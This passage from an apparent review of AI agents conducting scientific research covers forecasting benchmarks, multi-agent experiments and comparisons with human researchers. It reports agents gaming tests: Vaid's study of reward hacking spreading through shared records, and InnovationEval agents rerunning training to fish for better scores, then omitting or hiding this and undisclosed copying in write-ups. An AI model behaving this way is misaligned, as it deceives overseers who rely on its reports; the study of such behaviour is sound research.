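Ajith and colleagues measured the earlier steps separately to find the cause. The predicted teams and references were both more diverse than the real ones, so neither could explain the narrow output. They concluded that most of the loss of diversity happened when GPT-5 wrote the contributions. Ai2 also calls the generation step the bottleneck in *PreScience* (2026), an article about an earlier version with four tasks.

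The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't fully rule out the earlier steps as a cause of the similarity. The program was poor at choosing references, and a list can be varied because its papers have little to do with one another. GPT-5 might respond to such a list with a generic paper. ResearchTown had a similar problem when Yu and colleagues combined language models, biology, criminology and astronomy, and it produced a question that joined political language to white dwarf stars. A more direct test would give GPT-5 the real reference lists and measure whether its papers were still too similar.

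### When the model has already read the answer

A model can seem to predict a paper because it read that paper during training. *ExAnte* (2025) calls this use of later knowledge temporal leakage and lists research trend prediction among the affected tasks.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events only partly works. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on forecasting questions from before and after their training cut-offs, and an instruction to use no later knowledge removed only 48% of the difference in performance. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that models leak more later knowledge when told to assume that it is an earlier date than when told explicitly to use only information from before that date.

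It is safer to test a model on papers that appeared after its training data ends. Choi and colleagues did this most strictly. They used Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends in December 2023, and excluded any 2024 conference paper that had appeared as a preprint before 2024.

Yu and colleagues also chose conferences held after their model's cut-off, October 2023, but they say only that most of the papers came out after that date. They removed the hidden paper and any work from later years from its authors' publication lists. A follow-up paper from the same year could still have stayed in a profile and revealed part of the answer. Scores were similar in a separate test on 100 famous papers, some of which the model had probably seen, so memory probably didn't raise the main scores much.

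PreScience's test period begins in October 2024, just after GPT-5's cut-off, and the search tool hides the target paper and everything published later. Some of the other models have later cut-offs, and for three of them Ajith and colleagues compared scores for the months before and after the cut-off. GPT-5.2 fell from 5.71 to 5.60 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 5.05 to 5.01, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 4.90 to 5.06. These small changes suggest little leakage, although a model may have seen few papers from the month before its cut-off. Ai2's claim of "no risk of contamination" is too strong, because much of the data, but not all of it, is newer than the models.

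Li and colleagues suggest a cleaner test, in which forecasters record their predictions before the target papers exist. This prevents leakage but means waiting for the results.

### What a good match would prove

A close match between simulated and real research would show that a model can predict what a community tends to do next. That could help a scientist avoid duplicating other people's work or find a neglected topic. It would be weaker evidence that the model can do research, partly because the tests include the outcomes of some of the hardest decisions in the model's input. ResearchTown and PreScience's contribution task show the model which earlier papers turned out to matter. In one PreScience comparison, GPT-5 scored 5.62 when given about three key references per paper and 6.89 when given the full list of about 35. Even Academic Simulacra shows the model which scientists will work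 together.

The tests also reward conformity. If a field is about to spend a year on a mistaken idea, a forecaster scores best by predicting that idea, and a better idea that nobody pursued would get a low score. A high score also doesn't mean that the predicted paper was important. In PreScience, papers that later received many citations were about as easy to match as the others.

Some simulations aim to match the pattern of a whole field instead of single papers. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025), for example, uses agents as authors to study how citation networks grow. But a simulation can match a real pattern for the wrong reason. During PreScience's simulated year, the share of papers whose references cite one another moved towards the real figure even as the simulation became less realistic. Ajith and colleagues found that this happened because simulated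 papers had linked unrelated work and later papers then cited the same group.

Correctly predicting an experiment's result before anyone runs it would be stronger evidence of scientific understanding than predicting its topic. A rediscovery test can go further by having agents do the work that leads to a withheld finding, as in an experiment with the Station.

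## Controlled experiments on groups of agents

A group of agents usually uses more resources than one agent, so a better result from the group may only reflect the extra resources. Controlled experiments vary how the agents work together and try to hold resource use fixed. Resource use can be measured by the amount of text the models generate, the computing power the agents' own experiments use, or the number of agents and how long each one works. Whether a group outperforms a single agent can depend on which measure is used.

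### The Station's rediscovery test

The largest rediscovery test of open-ended research so far used the Station, the small community described earlier. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, the Station's builders, Wenyu Du and Stephen Chung, gave its agents the main questions of three papers that the ICLR conference had selected for oral presentation. The first question is whether an AI system trained on a box-pushing puzzle forms internal plans. The second is whether a language model's outputs are "low-rank", meaning that a few basic patterns can reproduce most of them. The third is how recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, represent time. The agents also received the materials needed to study each question, such as a trained model, but they did not receive the papers' findings and had no internet access.

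Each run lasted 300 ticks, and every agent took one turn per tick. The six agents (three on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5) chose their own directions, ran experiments and published papers in an internal archive. Du and Chung added two mechanisms to stop the agents from drifting towards easier questions. The supervising agent held the others to their chosen directions for at least 60 ticks, and every 50 ticks each agent had to review its own work as an outside human expert would. At the end, another agent combined the findings into a report of about 8,000 words.

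Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 "sub-discoveries". A GPT-5.5 grader counted a sub-discovery as recovered only if the report stated it and gave evidence for it. The comparison systems were AI Scientist-v2 and OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a root agent delegates work to others. Each had at least as much experiment time as the Station used on average.

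| System | Planning | Low-rank outputs | Memory for time | Average | Output per run (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station, 300 ticks | 75.8% | 70.4% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 5.8–11.0 |
| Station, first 100 ticks | 72.4% | 70.4% | 40.7% | 61.2% | 2.5–4.0 |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 15.4% | 1.8–4.3 |
| AI Scientist-v2, with three different models | 6.1–19.2% | 32.4–37.0% | 0–11.1% | 14.4–20.6% | 5.3–60.7 |

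Du and Chung did not match the number of tokens across systems, but differences in token count can't explain most of the gap. AI Scientist-v2 generated more text than the Station in most cases. Codex generated less text than a full Station run, but the Station had already recovered 61.2% of the sub-discoveries after 100 ticks. By then it had generated about as much text as Codex on two tasks and somewhat more on the third.

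Most of the findings the agents missed were deeper ones. On the planning task, they recovered nearly all the findings about how the system represents its future moves, but only about 60% of those about changing its plans by altering these representations. They also missed that it plans both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. On the low-rank task, they recovered only 18.5% of the findings about uses for the structure. On the third task, they often worked on improving the networks' memory, where they could track their progress with a score, and recovered only 7.4% of the findings about how some networks forget abruptly. One of the planning paper's authors also rated 24 agent proposals that fell outside the paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details.

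Without the two added mechanisms, recovery on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The average project also shortened from 67.0 ticks to 55.5, and agents built less on earlier results. Du and Chung removed both mechanisms together, so the effect of each is unknown, and they ran this ablation on only one task. Even without the mechanisms, the Station recovered three times as much as the best comparison system on that task, so most of its lead must come from something else, such as the mix of models or the shared archive. Du and Chung do not attribute the lead to decentralisation, because the systems differed in several ways at once.

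The test has other weaknesses. It covers only three questions, all in machine learning, and people had already found each one to be a productive line of research. The Station's builders also wrote the scoring scheme, and Chung co-wrote the planning paper, which is the basis for the task on which the Station did best. However, they fixed the scheme before the runs and published it. An author of the planning paper later graded six reports without knowing which system had produced them, and agreed with the automatic grader on 64 of 66 judgments. This supports the accuracy of the grading on that task, but it doesn't show that the scheme graded the right things.

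The sub-discoveries also depend on one another. On the planning task, the comparison systems looked for unsuitable representations early, which spoiled their later analyses. The gap between 76% and 6% may therefore come from a few early decisions. Some of the models may have been trained on the planning paper, but the comparison systems used the same models and recovered little.

Du and Chung also gave the Station two questions that were not based on a withheld paper. One was about subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait, such as a preference for cats, to another through unrelated data like lists of numbers. The agents found that the trait transfers best when training adjusts a part of the model that is neither very small nor very large. Human researchers reported the same pattern after the agents' training cutoff. A follow-up study found that the pattern disappears with enough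 data and a well-chosen learning rate.

### Sharing papers and forming teams

AgentRxiv, a preprint server that Schmidgall and Moor introduced in 2025, gave an early sign that agents gain from one another's papers. Agents that could read their own earlier papers found methods that raised a model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems by 11.4% relative to its starting level. The gain was 13.7% when several laboratories shared papers, but several laboratories also use more computing than one. Asaria and colleagues cite a fairer comparison with 16 agents, in which a network with principal investigators, review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents with the same budget.

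*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared a group of agents with other systems given the same amount of computing for experiments. The group normally has three analysts, which propose experiments, and six agents that run them. No agent is in charge. The agents discuss ideas on a forum, divide themselves into teams, criticise proposals before running them, and regroup when progress stalls. All of them can see a log of every result and a register of dead ends. The main comparison was with Autoresearch, Karpathy's single-agent loop, running on the same model.

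On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, AutoScientists, a group of agents, averaged the 74th percentile on public leaderboards, compared with the 66th for Autoresearch, a single agent. More than four fifths of this lead came from the nine drug-discovery tasks, and the two systems tied on protein engineering. A repeated test on one protein gives firmer evidence. Each system ran three times with the same number of experiments. The correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements averaged 0.838 for AutoScientists and 0.809 for Autoresearch, with little variation between runs.

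In language-model training, the group needed 34 experiments to reach the quality that the single agent reached after 65. Both systems then started from a program that AutoScientists had already improved. The group accepted seven further improvements in 93 experiments, and the single agent found none in 100. However, Gao and colleagues' count of seven includes a recalibration of the starting program's score for measurement noise.

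They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Heart-risk prediction for drugs | Cell communication | Protein binding | Language-model training (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.867 | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.9777 |
| No analysts | 0.738 | 0.858 | 0.813 | 0.9817 |
| No comments on others' work | 0.819 | 0.908 | 0.714 | 0.9814 |
| Fixed teams | 0.807 | 0.628 | 0.811 | 0.9833 |
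| Independent agents | 0.853 | 0.435 | 0.784 | 0.9833 |

The full AutoScientists system did best on every task, but partial coordination was sometimes worse than none. In predicting heart risk, for example, independent agents beat every version that kept only some of the coordination. AutoScientists also used more tokens than the single agent, though within the same order of magnitude. Its advantage is therefore clearest where experiments cost much more than the models' reasoning.

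### How to divide a hundred agents

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to use 100 agents that each work for 12 hours. The agents can all work alone, form one large team or split into ten teams of ten. A verifier scores every attempt, and only the best one counts. Team members share notes on a forum and have no manager or assigned roles. The agents run on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and work on 12 tasks that include writing fast code for graphics chips and formalising mathematics.

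Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested one. On two of those four tasks, the single large team did worse than the best of 100 separate agents.

A simple formula explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

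μ + σ × a(N)

Here a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. On a node classification task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts a best score of 81.7 for 100 single agents and 92.1 for ten teams of ten, because the teams' higher average more than makes up for their fewer attempts. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it has to rely on a higher average, but the average fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100.

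Wang and colleagues suggest that copying pulls a large team towards one solution, much like the herding in mathematical models of communication. But they ran only one to five teams of each large size. In the largest teams, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so a better forum might have helped. The method also needs a verifier to pick the winning team, and an open-ended task doesn't have one.

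### Managers and the spread of errors

When one agent managed the team, assigning the work and collecting the reports, teams of ten scored below both leaderless teams and independent agents on the three tasks that Wang and colleagues report. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of one another's findings only through it.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group across 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. A group with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning task, where each step limits the next, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Groups also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve about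 45% of a task's problems.

When independent agents' outputs went straight into the final answer, mistakes in their working were amplified by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked the outputs first. The studies probably reached different conclusions about managers because their tasks differed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a verifier already discarded bad solutions, so a manager mostly added delay. Many research conclusions have no such verifier, so Kim and colleagues' finding is more relevant to them, although none of the six benchmarks in that study involved open-ended research.

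*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi et al., 2026) compared two kinds of group on a version of Karpathy's training task. In one group, three workers proposed changes separately and a coordinator tried to merge the successful ones. In the other, specialists edited one program in turn before testing it. With five-minute training runs, the workers found seven improvements in 50 rounds and the specialists found three. But the workers could make up to four training runs per round, while the specialists normally made one, so the groups did not have equal training time. The workers' changes were repetitive, while the specialists tried more varied combinations but produced more programs that crashed.

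*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for using a single agent. A message can't contain more information about a problem than its writer had, so splitting the reasoning between agents can lose information but not add any, provided that a single agent makes perfect use of everything it has read. In the paper's experiments, single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require several linked facts when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. The argument is weaker for long research projects, where one agent may lose track of earlier work.

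### Debate and repeated sampling

Several of the proposed AI scientists rely on debate. A simpler alternative is to ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares the two methods using 23 small models. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers in all. Debate scored higher than a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on common-sense questions. Compared with a vote among nine independent answers, it had no advantage on the first two tests and scored 2.3 points lower on the third.

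*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also finds debate only slightly better than voting on average. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that corrected their own work in isolation did better than agents that debated. On a set of hard general-knowledge questions, all three models tested scored about three to six points higher when working alone, and they used less than half as many tokens.

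One reason is that reading uses part of the token budget. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives a simple proof. If each of n agents has a fixed number of tokens and must read a message of m tokens from every other agent, it has (n − 1)m fewer tokens for its own reasoning than an agent working alone. If more reasoning makes a correct answer more likely, repeated sampling does at least as well as debate unless the other agents' messages help enough to make up for the lost reasoning.

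Mixing different models in a team sometimes helps. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. These experiments also used questions with short answers, so votes were easy to count, but a majority vote doesn't work for a hundred different research proposals. Criticism may be more useful in research because it can prevent a wasted experiment. In AutoScientists, removing agents' comments on one another's work lowered the correlation on the protein-binding task from 0.873 to 0.714.

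### How cheating spreads

Agents that learn from one another can also learn to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with 20,111 agent sessions. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told them not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

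When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

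Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Agents copied the same cheat more often when it was marked as accepted, so the label does seem to act as permission. But other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission had a label. On the first problem, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. When the honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated,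 so the spread depends heavily on the task.

The results also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

An archive of agent-written papers resembles Vaid's shared record, since later agents can learn what the community approves of from which papers were accepted, and how to do it from the methods sections. An agent could copy a flawed analysis from an accepted paper without recognising it as a cheat. However, cheats may spread less easily through written descriptions than through code. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. Fresh agents that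 received only those agents' notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.

Criticism also works less well after a cheat has been accepted. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, much like a retraction, cut copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid therefore recommends hidden tests before acceptance. A research community could do something similar by having independent agents replicate a result before it enters the archive. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying. Deleting all failures would also remove records such as AutoScientists' register of dead ends, which agents use to avoid repeating them.

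## Agents and human researchers given the same question

A group of agents can beat a single agent and still fall short of a competent human researcher. Several tests published in 2026 compare agents' work with human work on the same problem, with conflicting results. In one, human experts rejected both papers written by agents. In another, an automated system reportedly beat published human methods on 86 of 107 problems. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the agents had to produce, what they started with and who graded them.

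### Shadow evaluations of two unpublished papers

In a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method and tried it on two papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agents could not have learned the findings in training or found them on the web. The graders had spent months on the same question, so they could see weaknesses that an ordinary reviewer might miss.

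The first question was about the "personas" of language models, which are their stable patterns of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether researchers can split a persona into separate traits, and measure and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data make the model less accurate, but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to make use of something specific to this type of model.

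Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for renting GPUs, its own computer and full web access. Each agent could delegate work to subagents, one of which reviewed the finished paper as a NeurIPS referee would, and could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened three times: to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline by 24 hours (included in the six days) and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

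The authors of the original papers gave these scores:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

David Africa, an author of the personas paper, called the agent's experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, objected to its main conclusion. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no signal from inside the model could work.

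The agents did better at the practical work. They surveyed the literature, debugged rented hardware and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Both graders said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and each found something interesting in the results. For example, the personas agent found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely, although training on the answers themselves can.

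### How the two projects failed

Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures that occurred in both projects. The first was poor judgment of what a publishable result requires. The agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets, many of them artificial or hand-picked, and then presented weak negative results as findings. They also began with their most ambitious idea, so the best ideas got the hastiest tests. An experiment with only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect will wrongly eliminate a good idea 70% of the time.

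The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds, and its reviews raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. But the reviews mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better experiment.

Both agents also failed to start over. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, documenting its negative result instead of returning to the search. It could have given the question to a new subagent with no record of the failed attempts.

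Both agents managed their resources badly. Each used less than half of its model credit, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The agents also lost track of instructions. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

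Some of these failures also appeared in earlier models. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) tested GPT-5 and other models of its generation on AI research tasks and found impatience, poor resource management and overreliance on standard templates.

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a dataset with real changes over time or place, rather than relying almost entirely on artificial ones, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution. It also had the opposite problem with money, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and leaving little for a larger test of the one it chose.

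### How much two cases can show

Two questions are a very small sample, and both came from empirical machine learning. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have undervalued a different approach. They also co-authored the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

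Bias can't explain the whole result, because the page count is a matter of fact and the agents' own reviewer also rejected the drafts. That reviewer was more generous than the human graders, usually giving a "weak reject". But its rejections aren't strong evidence of good judgment, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The comparison is also between six days of an agent's work and months of a human team's, and no person attempted the questions in six days. Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults, and the unspent budgets support this. The design is less convincing in requiring the agents to submit a paper. An agent that could have reported "no answer yet" might not have turned a few failed experiments into a general conclusion.

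### InnovationEval: finding a method that people had found

A test can avoid disputes between graders by using a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which the research group Epoch AI asks agents to invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented. Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper came out in January 2026, too late to be in the training data of the two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

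Each model received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. It had to propose ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop. Epoch AI then measured the model's gain over the existing method as a share of SDPO's gain.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the changes the task allowed, the share fell to 15%. That improvement seems to have come from earlier methods the model had access to. Fable 5's method didn't noticeably help, and Owen (2026) puts its share at 2% in the full report.

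Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had rerun nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, and the transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Rerunning can raise the score of even a useless method, because the best of several runs will usually beat the average by chance. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. Both also described their methods at length without making clear that these were mostly old, ineffective or both.

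Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, though its write-up didn't disclose this. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly. In a separate trial, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents also had trouble implementing a known idea.

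InnovationEval has so far covered only one human invention, SDPO. It also sets a high standard, because a published method has usually worked after many others failed. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours of computing might not have found anything as good as SDPO either. The low scores therefore show that agents can't yet match a successful human project, but they don't show how agents compare with an average one.

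### Everyday research work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as analysing data, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The first round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model's score was the share of the requirements for an employee's work that it met (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%, but every task still needed human correction.

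One mistake resembles those in the shadow evaluations. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how much of a researcher's work a model can do.

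### Improving on published methods

The most favourable comparison comes from a group at Google. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to improve on the method in a paper accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. One agent lists the method's limitations, and another proposes ways to overcome them, which the system ranks by novelty. Coding agents reproduce the original result on a small part of the benchmark, test the best ideas there, and run the successful ones on the whole benchmark.

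The system then revises its ideas using the records of successes and failures. In each round it also tries some untested ideas, so that it doesn't just make small changes to the ones that did best early on. Once it has picked the best idea, it runs ablations to find out which components matter. Finally it writes a paper, has a simulated reviewer criticise it and runs extra experiments to answer the criticism.

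ScientistTwo improved on the human result for 86 of 107 papers, with an average relative gain of 25.2%. The problems included robotics, neuroscience, privacy and game theory, so the success doesn't depend on a single benchmark. But a relative gain can make a small change look large. For example, cutting an error rate from 4% to 3% reduces error by 25% but raises accuracy only from 96% to 97%.

ScientistTwo also tunes its ideas on the same full benchmark used for its final score. Some of the gain may come from fitting that benchmark, as it may in the human papers. More importantly, the human researchers had already picked the problem, found a way to measure progress and produced a method that worked. ScientistTwo had to improve that method, which is useful research but a smaller part of the job.

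Agents have also beaten people in direct comparisons on scored tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, such as deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested each one in about half an hour on a single chip. The scores came from publicly available safety benchmarks.

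Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks as the agents. The agents' best methods did better than the researchers'. These methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents had not just learned to pass particular tests. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results. However, eight hours is a short time to devise and test a training method, and the result doesn't show how the agents would compare with a team that had several months.

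### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the model-training contest in which Muon was an early human success. It gives a rare record of what many skilled people achieved on one measurable problem. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) reports 153 runs in which 18 models worked on a version that counts the training steps needed to reach a fixed quality. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600, so a model that reached s steps had closed this share of the gap:

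(3,290 − s) / (3,290 − 2,600)

The agents knew that a better method existed, but they had no internet access and couldn't look it up. Each run had eight powerful graphics chips. Prime Intellect launched at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one. These are some of the results:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result (steps) | Length of best run | Share of gap closed |
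|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |

No agent beat the human record. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because Prime Intellect required stronger statistical evidence than the contest does. The contest accepted the starting method at 3,250 steps, 40 fewer than under Prime Intellect's rule. If the human record also needed 40 more steps under that rule, Fable 5 would have closed about 87% of the gap.

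The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps, more than the 35 that separated Fable 5 from Opus 5. Fable 5's final lead is much larger, but its best run lasted three times as long.

Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or attributed a crash to it when their own code was at fault. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, retried failed ideas when other parts of the method had changed, and removed additions that no longer helped. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and couldn't tell whether this was because of the contest or a real limit of the models.

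In an earlier test, in May 2026, Prime Intellect reported that agents exceeded its human baseline. Kirgis and colleagues list this test among the successes on tasks with a score. But the agents could read other people's submissions to the contest, and Prime Intellect suspected that they had focused on these too much. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a clearer difference between generations of models in a similar contest to train an image classifier. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor changes, such as shortening the training schedule, while Fable added new elements to a stronger starting method.

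METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the speedrun to compare the costs of agents and people. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which people make more progress for the money than an agent does. The budget includes labour, model fees and computing for experiments. METR's preliminary estimates of the horizon ranged from $0 to $3,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, so even at the top of METR's range, agents were cheaper only for roughly the first 1%.

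### The same models with different results

Several of these tests used the same models, so differences between models can't fully explain why their results differ. Opus 4.8 beat experienced researchers at reducing bad behaviour but wrote both of the rejected papers. Fable 5 closed four fifths of the gap in the speedrun but achieved 2% of the gain in InnovationEval.

Having a score helps but can't fully explain the results, since both the speedrun and InnovationEval have one. In the speedrun, many small improvements add up, and an agent can try them one by one. SDPO is a single larger idea, and smaller changes to the existing method may not add up to the same gain. Anthropic also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues didn't use it. Those limits might have lowered its score in InnovationEval, although it still came first in the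 speedrun.

The amount of human effort already spent on a problem also matters. Researchers usually stop improving a method once it is good enough to publish at a conference, which leaves easy gains for ScientistTwo. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, these gains are the low apples. Most of the 107 papers still had some, but the speedrun record had few left because competitors had spent many months picking them. An agent could therefore beat 86 published methods and still fail to beat one heavily contested record.

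METR (2026) found a similar contrast within its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some difficult software tasks that no earlier public model had solved, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. The later Mythos 5.2 improved substantially on tasks with a verifier, mainly because of its results on a low-budget version of the speedrun. METR (2026) still thought this model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

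A score may also affect how honestly agents report their work. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the shadow evaluations. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, and GPT-5.6 Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. In InnovationEval, the same model inflated its score and left the reruns out of its write-up. One run of each kind is weak evidence, but InnovationEval gave the agent a score to raise, and random variation made that easy.

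Prime Intellect had seen agents exploit random variation in earlier speedruns, so it changed its rules to prevent this. To claim a record, an agent had to train its method eight times from starting points it couldn't alter, and a program it couldn't edit checked the average result. Hundreds of audits found no cheating under these rules.

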